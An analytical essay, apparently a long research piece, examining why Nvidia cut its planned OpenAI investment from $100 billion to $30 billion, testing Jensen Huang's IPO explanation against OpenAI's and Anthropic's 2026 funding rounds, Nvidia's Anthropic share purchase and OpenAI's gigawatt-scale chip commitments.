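The change cut the most Nvidia could lose on its new OpenAI shares from $100 billion to $30 billion, but it probably increased Nvidia's exposure in the short run. Under the September plan, Nvidia would have invested about $20 billion by the end of 2026 if the first gigawatt had come online on time, and more only if OpenAI had built a second almost immediately. Under the new deal, Nvidia expected to have invested all $30 billion by about the same time.

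The $100 billion plan would also have let Nvidia withhold later instalments if OpenAI fell behind with its data centres. The February announcement included no such condition. Nvidia may have secured one privately, since its commitments carried "contingencies", but otherwise it would owe the $30 billion however many gigawatts OpenAI built.

With instalments spread over several years, the price Nvidia paid for each batch of shares would also have risen or fallen with OpenAI's value. In February it instead bought all its new shares at one price. A rise or fall of a third in OpenAI's share price would change the value of those shares by about $10 billion.

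Two features of the new deal reduced Nvidia's risk. Amazon and SoftBank said they were buying preferred shares, whose owners usually get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company fails or is sold cheaply. Nvidia presumably received the same kind, since it invested in the same round. The February announcement also did not mention leasing, which would have left Nvidia with much of the loss in value as the chips aged.

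In return, Nvidia gave up some influence over OpenAI's choice of chips, because the $30 billion, as announced, did not depend on OpenAI installing Nvidia systems. OpenAI could spend it on Cerebras chips, salaries or office rent, though Méndez and Hu's source said much of it would go to Nvidia.

OpenAI benefited mainly because it could use Nvidia's money to help build data centres, rather than having to finish them before receiving it. It gave up as much as $70 billion in possible later funding from Nvidia, but that money had never been certain, and the other investors in the round committed $92 billion.

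When the round closed, OpenAI reported revenue of $2 billion a month, so the $122 billion equaled about five years of sales at that rate. It had also expanded its bank credit line to about $4.7 billion, less than a tenth of the $50 billion or more that Huang had said a single gigawatt would cost.

The new funding was still not fully secure. Without Amazon's conditional $35 billion, the round came to $87 billion, and $20 billion of that depended on SoftBank making later payments with borrowed money. OpenAI no longer had to bring a gigawatt online to receive each new payment from Nvidia, but to collect Amazon's $35 billion, the largest remaining sum, it would have to meet agreed milestones or go public by the end of 2028.

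## Does going public explain the decision?

By the time Huang spoke at the Morgan Stanley conference, Nvidia had already settled on $30 billion. The only reason he gave for not going further was that OpenAI was "going to go public". Written out in full, his argument seems to be:

1. OpenAI will list its shares towards the end of 2026.
2. A listed company no longer holds private funding rounds.
3. Nvidia will therefore lose its chance to invest the other $70 billion.

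Huang stated only the first step, and the other two are the most natural way to get from it to his conclusion.

Even if every step is true, the argument only explains why Nvidia would not invest after the listing. It doesn't explain why Nvidia stopped at $30 billion beforehand, since an investor who thinks a good opportunity will soon end would normally buy more while it lasts. The listing Huang expected was still most of a year away, and the funding round was still open. OpenAI had written on 27 February that it expected "additional financial investors" to join, and other investors added $12 billion by the end of March.

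The argument that going public explains the decision is stronger if Huang was thinking of the original instalments. Nvidia would have paid only about $20 billion of them by the end of 2026, and would then have owed up to $80 billion more to a listed company. The argument therefore depends largely on whether a supplier can keep investing in a customer after it lists.

### Buying shares before, during and after an IPO

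Before an IPO, investors in a private round can negotiate the price and special terms, such as preferred shares, regular access to the accounts or payment in instalments. A company can keep selling shares this way until shortly before the listing. In the United States, it can send regulators a confidential draft of its listing documents and has to publish them only 15 days before it starts marketing the shares.

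In an IPO, banks collect orders, set one price with the company and divide the shares among the buyers. The company can also sell a block of shares to a chosen investor in a separate private deal at the same time.

After an IPO, a company can still issue new shares directly to one investor at a price they negotiate, which is called a private placement. This would have given OpenAI cash for data centres, just as the September plan would have. If the investor had instead bought existing shares on the exchange, the money would have gone to the shareholders who sold them.

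Nvidia knew how to invest in listed companies. On 18 September 2025, four days before it announced the OpenAI letter, it agreed to buy $5 billion of new shares at $23.28 each from Intel, which has been listed since 1971. As with OpenAI, the investment came with a commercial partnership, in this case to develop chips together. Later that autumn, Nvidia agreed to smaller purchases of new shares from two other listed companies, Nokia and Synopsys.

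The Intel purchase was only a fourteenth of $70 billion, so it shows that the method exists but not that it would work at every size. Amazon's deal with OpenAI is closer in scale. Like Nvidia, Amazon sells computing to OpenAI, and in February it tied $35 billion of its investment to a milestone or an IPO. According to GeekWire, Amazon redacted the milestone in its public filing, but reaching it could require Amazon to pay on five business days' notice. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* adds that Amazon's commitment would lapse if the companies ended their cloud partnership.

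An IPO would therefore have triggered a large investment from Amazon. SoftBank's terms also allowed a listing to bring its later payments forward. Nvidia invested in the same round as both companies and could have asked for something similar, such as a contract to buy more shares as each gigawatt came online, whether or not OpenAI had listed. Nobody has reported that Nvidia asked for such terms.

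PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* reports that Amazon finished paying. It did so by about the end of July 2026, when OpenAI was still private, so Amazon didn't need the IPO in the end.

In March Huang gave OpenAI's IPO as his reason for not investing, but a month earlier, in a CNBC interview on 3 February, he had treated it as a chance to invest. "There's no drama involved," he said then of Nvidia's plans for OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Nvidia will consider investing in OpenAI IPO, CEO Huang tells CNBC* (2026).

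The two statements can be reconciled, since buying some shares in an IPO is a much smaller commitment than investing $70 billion. Suresh took the March remark to mean only that the larger investment would probably not happen before the IPO. If he was right, Huang left open what Nvidia might do afterwards, but the IPO can't have been what ruled out the larger investment, because the remark was about the months before it.

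### Why $70 billion would be harder after a listing

The size of the purchase is the best argument for Huang's explanation. When he spoke, the largest IPO in history was Saudi Aramco's in 2019, which raised just under $30 billion. Nvidia's $70 billion would have been more than twice that, from a single buyer. Buying the shares gradually on the exchange would have taken a long time and probably pushed up the price. It would also have been legally awkward, because Nvidia knows about OpenAI's chip orders before the public does, and insider-trading law restricts buying shares based on such knowledge.

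A private placement would avoid most of those problems, but OpenAI's other shareholders would have a say that they don't have in a private round. They could complain or sue if they thought the board had sold shares too cheaply to a supplier or paid too much for the supplier's chips. OpenAI would also have to disclose its most important contracts. Outsiders could then see much more clearly how much of Nvidia's money was coming back to Nvidia, which was already a sensitive issue for both companies.

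Nvidia might also have lost some protection. Preferred shares usually turn into ordinary shares when a company lists, and later investors usually buy ordinary shares too. There are exceptions, for example when Goldman Sachs, a listed bank, sold $5 billion of preferred shares to Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway in September 2008, but that was during a financial crisis, and a healthy company has little reason to offer such terms.

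Price is a weaker argument. At the February valuation, with Nvidia investing the full $100 billion, the extra $70 billion would have bought 70 ÷ 910, or about 7.7% of OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI had instead listed at $1 trillion, the top of the range that Reuters had reported, and sold $70 billion of new shares to Nvidia on top:

70 ÷ (1,000 + 70) ≈ 6.5%

Nvidia would have received about a sixth less for its money. That was a reason to buy before the IPO, which Nvidia could have done but didn't.

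Huang also may not have minded the disclosure much. Later in March, at Nvidia's GTC conference, he told analysts he wished OpenAI and Anthropic were public, "because then you'll see what I see" (Constellation Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026* (2026)). He said they were increasing revenue by $1 billion or $2 billion a week. He presumably meant annualised revenue, the amount a company would earn in a year at its current rate, since OpenAI's actual revenue was then about $2 billion a month. Published accounts would help Nvidia if they convinced investors that its biggest customers could pay their bills.

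But if Huang could see growth that the public could not, Nvidia had an unusually good reason to buy more shares before the public learned of it.

A listing would have made a $70 billion investment slower, more public and open to challenge by other shareholders, but I would not call any of these obstacles decisive. The main American exchanges generally require a shareholder vote on a private placement only when it amounts to 20% or more of the company, and a $70 billion investment would have been well below that threshold.

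### The listing slips to 2027

Huang's forecast was reasonable in March. When the funding round closed at the end of that month, the Wall Street Journal also expected an IPO by the end of the year, according to Wealth Professional's *OpenAI’s mega raise tests how much AI hype money can buy*. On 8 June OpenAI confirmed that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1, the document an American company must file before it sells shares to the public. It said it had not decided on a date (Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026)).

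On 25 June Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering delaying its IPO until 2027 because technology shares had become volatile (PYMNTS, 2026, *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers*). In August Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*).

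In an interview with Fortune on 11 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026. "I would say not 2026," he said, adding that "everything happening with safety" made this "an ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic over safety, setting off calls to slow AI development.

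A second Fortune article, Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), says in its headline that markets "aren't the culprit". That is hard to accept in full, because Bloomberg had reported a possible delay, and blamed the markets for it, eleven weeks before Altman gave his explanation. Safety may well have led OpenAI to decide on the delay in September, but the company was already considering a 2027 IPO by then.

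By 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Huang got the date wrong, but so did most people, and a bad forecast doesn't mean he was insincere in March. The delay also helps test his explanation. If the approaching IPO was preventing a larger investment, Nvidia now had several more months to make one.

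### OpenAI asks private investors again

OpenAI also sought private money in those months. In September it hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). Two investors told Reuters that the starting valuation was $1.5 trillion, so OpenAI may have begun with a range. In early October it was talking to MGX and the American fund manager BlackRock (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock*).

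Some investors thought the valuation was too high. By 22 October OpenAI had cut it to $1.25 trillion, not counting the new money, and investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were expected to lead the round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI was presenting the round as an "opportunistic" bridge to a possible IPO. OpenAI had already filed its draft S-1 by then, so preparing to go public had not ended its private rounds.

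The round went badly. OpenAI wanted signatures by the end of October, and on 6 November it closed a first part worth $11 billion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A few days later CNBC put the total at $15 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). The Financial Times still reported about $11 billion on 1 December, so that is probably how much had closed, and CNBC's figure may have included money that was only promised.

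By December OpenAI had cut its target to $20 billion at most, leaving it about $9 billion short, and had given investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that no wealthy client had shown interest and that existing investors had faced "lots of arm twisting". The newspaper pointed to an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, and to Anthropic's stock market debut in November at a lower price than investors had first expected.

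OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue had grown by more than 70% in that quarter. It has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, up from $35 billion in 2026. Radar Digital cites a report in The Information that OpenAI could still use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, so even a full $20 billion would cover only about half of its 2027 needs.

### Whether Nvidia took part

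Nvidia probably stayed out of the autumn round, since none of these reports names it as an investor. Reuters' sources named SoftBank and MGX. The Financial Times listed both as expected participants, along with Coatue and the venture capital firms Founders Fund, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. Such lists are often incomplete, and the round was still open in early December, but reporters who knew Nvidia was investing would be unlikely to leave out the best-known name in the industry.

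It could certainly have afforded to join. The missing $9 billion is about one week of Nvidia's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

Events in the autumn of 2026 are the best test so far of Huang's reason, and they count against it. OpenAI was still private and was struggling to find buyers for the shares it was selling privately. If Nvidia had wanted to invest more and only the IPO had stopped it, it could have invested then.

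The test isn't conclusive, though. The price was 47% above the previous round's closing valuation, and Nvidia may have found it too high, as others did. Nobody has reported whether OpenAI asked Nvidia for money. The $30 billion round was also too small for a $70 billion investment.

The individual investments were also far smaller than before. According to *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方* (2026), on the Chinese news site Jiemian (界面), the Emirati group was expected to invest several billion dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were discussing a few hundred million each. SoftBank had committed $30 billion in February. Huang was therefore right, in a way, that the chance to invest on the old scale was ending. But it ended because OpenAI set out to raise much less and then struggled to raise even that, not because it had listed.

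### A sufficient reason, or a convenient one

The IPO alone does not explain the decision to drop the $100 billion plan. Nvidia could have bought more shares before the listing, and it had legal ways to buy more afterwards.

Huang also brought up the IPO late. ForkLog notes that by the end of February Nvidia had warned twice in its quarterly reports that the deal might fail, and the only explanation Wu and Lichtenberg quoted from Huang was that Nvidia had never committed itself. In the published quotations, he didn't give the IPO as a reason until 4 March, after Nvidia had agreed to the smaller sum. The IPO looks mostly like a convenient explanation for why the original plan failed, because it let Huang close the subject without criticising a customer or admitting to doubts about one.

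The IPO is a more believable explanation for why Nvidia did not expect to invest the other $70 billion later. Huang may well have thought that a listed OpenAI would have other sources of money and that a huge share purchase by its main chip supplier would be more trouble than it was worth. That would make the IPO a contributing reason, though probably not the main one.

OpenAI's S-1, which it must publish before it lists, may provide better evidence. If the filing shows that OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia includes a right to buy shares in the IPO or later, then the listing did not prevent further investment. Drafts of the abandoned September agreement would be more useful, though they may never be released. If they contain a clause ending Nvidia's instalments when OpenAI went public, Huang's reason would be much stronger than it now looks.

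Whether Nvidia buys shares when OpenAI lists will also be informative. Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at a valuation below $1.25 trillion if the mood around AI doesn't change. If Nvidia turns down shares at a lower price than private investors paid in November, it will be hard to believe that the IPO held it back.

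## The $10 billion in Anthropic

Anthropic went public in November 2026, ahead of OpenAI, and Nvidia bought $10 billion of its shares alongside the offering. Nvidia had promised a year earlier to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. In March, Huang had said that Nvidia's $10 billion investment in Anthropic would probably be its last in the company. The November purchase seems to contradict him unless it only fulfilled the earlier promise.

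### What the three companies agreed

Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced the original agreement on 18 November 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). Nvidia would invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to BTW Media. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Microsoft's Azure cloud and to contract for up to one gigawatt more. Anthropic's $30 billion commitment was firmer than the investors' pledges, which set only maximum amounts.

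Azure would run this capacity on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems, so when the companies mentioned a gigawatt of extra capacity and a gigawatt of Nvidia systems, they were probably describing the same gigawatt. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) instead counts up to one gigawatt from Azure and a similar amount of additional compute.

Anthropic and Nvidia also agreed to work together on engineering for the first time. They would adapt Anthropic's models to run faster and more cheaply on Nvidia's hardware, and Nvidia would take Anthropic's needs into account when designing later chips.

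### A customer with other suppliers

Both the sum and the capacity were a tenth of what Nvidia had discussed with OpenAI two months before, so Nvidia offered both labs about $10 billion per gigawatt. Unlike in the OpenAI deal, the companies did not say that Nvidia would pay Anthropic as the capacity came online. They also had a conditional agreement, which is firmer than OpenAI's letter of intent.

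Because Anthropic was buying through a cloud company, Microsoft also took on the risk that Anthropic would stop paying. If that happened, Microsoft would have to find another customer for the computing capacity, while Nvidia would already have its money for the chips. Nvidia would have carried that risk itself under the leases it had discussed with OpenAI.

Anthropic depends on Nvidia less than OpenAI does. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it trained and ran Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and matched each job to the chip that suited it best. In May it announced agreements for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and five gigawatts of TPUs from Google and the chip designer Broadcom. It also rented GPUs from SpaceX. Amazon remained its main cloud provider.

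The Azure contract has grown since, but it is only about a twentieth of Anthropic's total commitments. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the final IPO prospectus, reports that Anthropic owed Microsoft at least $47.2 billion through June 2033. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts all of Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Nvidia's share of Anthropic's spending is probably larger than Microsoft's, because other suppliers also rent Nvidia chips to Anthropic.

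Nvidia arguably gains more from a stake in a customer like Anthropic than from a stake in one that already buys most of its chips from Nvidia. That makes it harder to see why Nvidia would want to stop at $10 billion.

### Anthropic's listing plans in March 2026

Huang's reason for not investing further in OpenAI applied to Anthropic only if he expected it to go public too, and Anthropic had not announced whether it would. Hills wrote in a February headline, in *Anthropic Closes $30 Billion Series G at $380 Billion Valuation*, that the company was considering an IPO later that year. This is thin evidence, but it shows that the idea was already being discussed.

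On 1 June, about three months after Huang spoke, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock market regulator. This was the first formal step towards a listing, though the company wrote only that it now had "the option to go public".

Huang's hint about Anthropic proved more accurate than his forecast about OpenAI, since Anthropic went public before the end of the year. As an investor and supplier, he may have known more than the public. Based on public information in March, an Anthropic IPO was likely but had no known date.

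### Quarrels over the Pentagon and China

Other explanations circulated in March, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which fit the timing. Anthropic had refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, five days before Huang's talk, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that military contractors could no longer do business with it. Nvidia had good reason to stay on good terms with the administration, because it needs government licences to sell advanced chips to China.

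Little besides the dates supports this. None of Huang's published remarks from the talk connects the investment to the Pentagon. He also promised Anthropic more capacity in the same talk, which he is unlikely to have done if he was worried about being seen with the company. The dispute can't explain why he said much the same about OpenAI, which had just reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

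The disagreement about China was older. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants strict limits on exports of advanced chips to China, and in January 2026 he compared selling them there to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia would lose sales under those limits. Huang wants to sell to China and has argued that American technology should be the world's standard.

But they were already arguing about this in public in the spring of 2025, months before Nvidia agreed to invest. Amodei's comparison was harsher than anything he had said before and may have soured relations, but the quarrel did not stop Nvidia from promising $10 billion or from buying $10 billion of shares the next November. The only support for the quarrel as an explanation of what Huang said in March is that it would have given him a motive.

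Another possibility is that Anthropic did not need Nvidia's money. It raised $30 billion in February, and by the autumn it had $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He also notes that it had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. Those figures are strong evidence that Anthropic could choose its investors, but they don't show that it turned Nvidia away, and nobody has reported that it did.

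### Two private rounds and a listing

Anthropic had reached its Series G funding round by February 2026, at a valuation of $380 billion. The next round, in May, valued it at $965 billion.

| | Money raised | Valuation | Nvidia's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series G, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion post-money | Probably some of the $10 billion promised in 2025 |
| Series H, May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion post-money | None reported |
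| IPO and private placement, November 2026 | $119.5 billion, including about $2 billion for existing shareholders | $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion with shares still to be issued | $10 billion |

AllMind lists Microsoft and Nvidia among the Series G investors and calls their investments "follow-on", which suggests new money. Hills reports that the round included commitments announced earlier. The simplest explanation consistent with both is that Nvidia paid part of its 2025 commitment in February, three weeks before Huang said the investment would probably be the last.

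Nvidia seems to have stayed out of Series H in May, as Huang had said it probably would. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* lists the lead investors, three memory chip makers (Micron, Samsung and SK hynix) and $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, but not Nvidia. The list may be incomplete.

By September, Anthropic hoped to raise up to $100 billion in its IPO at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to *Nvidia in talks to invest in Anthropic’s mega IPO, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times. Two people told Reuters that Nvidia was in talks with Anthropic to become an anchor investor, a large buyer whose early commitment reassures others. One of them said Nvidia was considering investing up to $10 billion.

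Anthropic published its S-1 in October and began presenting the shares to investors on 10 November. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed a week later, still gave an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The final price was $83. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale had closed and that its shares had begun trading on Nasdaq the day before.

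At $83 a share, the shares outstanding after the sale were worth about $1.10 trillion, by Cape Fear Advisors' count. Including shares that Anthropic may still have to issue to employees, Amazon and others brings the total to about $1.51 trillion. This larger figure is comparable with the $2 trillion of September and probably with the private valuations. The IPO price was therefore above the prospectus range but well below what investors had talked about two months earlier.

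The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day, 17% above the IPO price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). They fell to $88.91 on the second day.

The sale also weakens the argument that a listing would make a very large investment impractical. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, more than twice the record that stood in March, and Anthropic then set a new record by raising $81.3 billion before its banks sold additional shares (both figures are from CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026)). Stock market investors were able to provide far more money than any listing had sought when Huang spoke, although it came from many investors rather than a single buyer.

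### Old promise or new money

Nvidia bought its Anthropic shares in a private placement, separate from the IPO but at the same price. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares in the placement to seven technology companies: Nvidia, Google, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of TSMC, the company that manufactures Nvidia's chips. Nvidia and Google were the largest buyers, with $10 billion each. Nvidia received 120,481,927 shares, or about 0.9% of Anthropic.

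All seven bought Class N shares, which have the same claim on profits as ordinary shares but generally no vote. They turn into voting shares if the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. The seven did not sign a lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after an IPO, but securities law still restricts how soon they can resell. At the price on 20 November, Nvidia's new shares were worth about $10.7 billion.

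Cape Fear Advisors links this purchase to the 2025 agreement, but says the link is its own inference. The sums match, Nvidia never announced that it had paid the first $10 billion in full, and the newsletter's tally shows no Nvidia shares apart from the new ones.

That last point is weaker than it looks, because a prospectus only has to identify shareholders who own more than 5%, and Nvidia's earlier stake was probably below that. Even $10 billion invested at the February valuation of $380 billion would have bought only about 2.6%.

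The evidence that Nvidia's investment is new money seems stronger. Reuters' sources said in September that Nvidia was in talks and "considering" an investment, which is an odd way to describe fulfilling an earlier commitment. Cape Fear Advisors quotes passages from the prospectus that tie Google's and AMD's purchases to earlier commitments, but for Nvidia it relies on an Nvidia filing from 2025 instead. Zinner likewise describes Google's and AMD's purchases, but not Nvidia's, as drawing on earlier commitments.

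In 2025, Nvidia promised to invest "up to" $10 billion in Anthropic. If it paid any of that in the Series G round in February, another $10 billion in November took its total above that limit, so at least part of the November money was new. If it had paid the full $10 billion by March, as Huang's words "our $10 billion investment" might suggest, all of the November money was new and Nvidia has now invested $20 billion in Anthropic.

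Nvidia has disclosed very little about its Anthropic investment. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with everything its partners had filed with the regulator that year up to 13 November, and found that Nvidia's filings did not name Anthropic. In its results on 17 November, Nvidia reported $20 billion of commitments to invest in other companies but did not say whether they included the Anthropic purchase.

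Nvidia's 2025 investment in Anthropic was most likely not its last. Anthropic named Nvidia as a buyer in a filing on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026). New management does not explain the change, because Huang resigned two days after the filing. He had said the 2025 investment would "probably" be the last, and he may have changed his mind as Anthropic grew.

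If so, waiting meant that Nvidia paid roughly three times as much per share as the February investors did. Its $10 billion bought about 0.7% of Anthropic in November, counting shares still to be issued, as private valuations normally do. The same sum would have bought 2.6% in February, which later share sales would have diluted to a little over 2%.

### Suppliers that keep investing after a listing

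The placement shows that a chip supplier can buy a large block of shares in a lab on the day it goes public, at a price set by other investors. Two of the other buyers also have agreements that continue now that Anthropic is listed.

AMD agreed in July 2026 to supply Anthropic with hardware and to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as AMD delivered the chips and Anthropic put them to use. AMD bought $2.5 billion of that at the IPO and will buy up to $2.5 billion more if it delivers enough of the hardware. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had promised up to $40 billion in April, $10 billion of it immediately and the rest when Anthropic met certain milestones. After Google's purchase in November, $10 billion of further financing remained available.

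AMD's arrangement is close to the one Nvidia had planned with OpenAI, and the lawyers who wrote it evidently found a way for it to continue through an IPO. At $5 billion, it is no bigger than Nvidia's Intel purchase, so the same doubt about size applies. But it was possible to pay in stages before and after a company goes public, so if OpenAI's approaching IPO was the obstacle in March, the difficulty must have been the size of the payments.

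## What became of the ten gigawatts

Under the September 2025 plan, Nvidia was to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI was to install at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems. The investment shrank to $30 billion, but the chip orders did not. By August 2026, Nvidia put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts. Much of that was still planned, and OpenAI had also arranged to get a great deal of computing power from other chip companies.

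### Five gigawatts in February

When OpenAI announced its funding round on 27 February, it divided its five gigawatts of Vera Rubin capacity into three for inference and two for training. It then had more than 900 million weekly users, so it makes sense that answering them needed more capacity than training new models. Reuters' sources said Nvidia's chips were too slow at inference, but OpenAI still wanted three gigawatts of them for that work.

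OpenAI wrote only that the expanded partnership included "the use of" this capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI "has committed to using" it under the terms of Nvidia's stake. A week earlier, *Nvidia Pivots To $30 Billion Direct Stake In OpenAI* (Mishra, 2026) had described the $30 billion as separate from the old ten-gigawatt milestones. Both reports can be right, since OpenAI may have promised to use the capacity even if Nvidia's investment did not depend on when it did so.

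OpenAI's older Nvidia systems (Hopper and Blackwell) run in Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave data centres. The announcement did not name the companies that would host the five new gigawatts. Amazon is likely to be one of them, since Huang said in March that Nvidia was expanding there on OpenAI's behalf. *英伟达电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Nvidia's earnings call, reports that in August Amazon was planning to install another two million Nvidia GPUs. However, Amazon has many other customers for them.

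OpenAI rents this capacity, so most of the Nvidia orders attributed to it came from cloud companies that expected it to pay rent.

### The first gigawatt

Nvidia and OpenAI announced in September 2025 that the first gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems was due in the second half of 2026, but it will probably be late.

In July, Roach (2026) reported in *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* that a rack of the new Vera Rubin hardware was running OpenAI workloads in Nvidia's own laboratory. The rack held 72 GPUs, while a gigawatt needs roughly 350,000, based on Nvidia's figures for the Ohio site. In June, Tech Times expected deliveries to OpenAI to start in the autumn (*NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B*, 2026).

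Nvidia's sales give a rough upper limit on how much OpenAI could have received. Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion from all customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. On the August call, Huang said that Nvidia could earn about $40 billion for each gigawatt of Vera Rubin:

20 ÷ 40 = 0.5 gigawatts

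The estimate is rough, because a customer that buys its networking equipment elsewhere pays Nvidia less per gigawatt, but it suggests that Nvidia had sold about half a gigawatt worldwide by late October.

Installation also takes time. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that the largest cloud companies brought Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time they had needed for Grace Blackwell. Even if OpenAI's providers had received every system Nvidia sold up to 25 October, they would still have needed another half a gigawatt by about the end of November to run a full gigawatt by the end of December. They would have needed as much in five weeks as Nvidia had just sold to all its customers in a quarter.

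Nvidia reported on 17 November that its Vera Rubin racks had shipped, but by early December neither company appears to have announced that OpenAI's first gigawatt was running. A delay would have held up a $10 billion payment to OpenAI under the old plan, whereas under the new one it mainly leaves OpenAI with less computing power than it hoped for.

### Twelve gigawatts, sixteen, and $600 billion

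Nvidia published its larger count in August 2026, when it agreed to guarantee part of the cost of a data centre site in Ohio that OpenAI will rent. Nvidia's post, *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, puts OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia compute through 2030. That could grow to about 16 gigawatts if Nvidia extends its Ohio arrangement from 4.25 gigawatts to the whole site. Nvidia values the opportunity "at these levels" at roughly $600 billion.

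Nvidia did not specify which level it meant, and the two possibilities give quite different prices:

600 ÷ 12 = $50 billion per gigawatt

600 ÷ 16 = $37.5 billion per gigawatt

The second is more plausible. In the same post, Nvidia valued the first 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio at $150 billion to $200 billion, or $35 billion to $47 billion per gigawatt. Huang's figure of $40 billion for Vera Rubin falls in that range. He gave lower figures for older generations, about $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $18 billion for Hopper. Some of OpenAI's existing capacity uses those generations, so including it would bring the average further below $50 billion.

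A figure of $50 billion per gigawatt is possible. Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt has more than doubled in two generations, and much of the 12 gigawatts will use chips it has not released yet. Huang's estimates also vary. In November 2025 he put Grace Blackwell at about $30 billion per gigawatt. But if the $600 billion covers all 16 gigawatts, about $140 billion of it depends on an extension that Nvidia wrote it "may" choose to make, and the 12 gigawatts alone would be worth about $450 billion.

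### How much of it OpenAI has signed

The 12 gigawatts include "planned commitments," which have not yet been made. Nvidia did not say how much of the total they account for, but other figures allow a partial estimate.

The 12 gigawatts must include the first 4.25 in Ohio, because adding the site's other 3.75 brings the total to about 16. That leaves 7.75 gigawatts elsewhere. If this includes the five from February, the remaining 2.75 would cover the Hopper and Blackwell systems OpenAI already uses and any other contracts. OpenAI's new capacity since the letter of intent would then be at least 9.25 gigawatts (5 + 4.25), close to the original ten. This assumes that none of the February capacity is in Ohio, which neither company has confirmed.

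The running systems are the most certain part. The February capacity comes next, because OpenAI announced it as agreed, though without dates or prices. Ohio is the least certain, because an agreement to occupy a site is not an order for chips. OpenAI's agreement there is for up to roughly eight gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts expected by 2028, according to a Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). Nvidia plans to release its Feynman generation in 2028, so most of the Ohio halls will probably use chips that no customer can buy today, and OpenAI is unlikely to have fixed a price for them.

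The $600 billion figure is less firm than the December 2025 sales outlook, which, Fortune reported, left out the unsigned OpenAI deal. The $600 billion is nearly six times the revenue OpenAI expects in 2027, and OpenAI also has to pay its other suppliers.

### OpenAI's other chip suppliers

OpenAI signed most of its other large chip deals within five months of the letter of intent.

| Supplier | Announced size | How the parties pay for it |
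|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | 10 GW of chips that OpenAI designs, by the end of 2029 | Broadcom is looking for outside financing |
| AMD | 6 GW | OpenAI and its cloud providers buy the chips, and AMD gives OpenAI the right to AMD shares |
| Amazon | About 2 GW of its Trainium chips | Amazon owns the chips and rents them to OpenAI, in which it has also invested |
| Cerebras | Up to 750 MW, through 2028 | Cerebras provides the data centres and OpenAI pays for their use |

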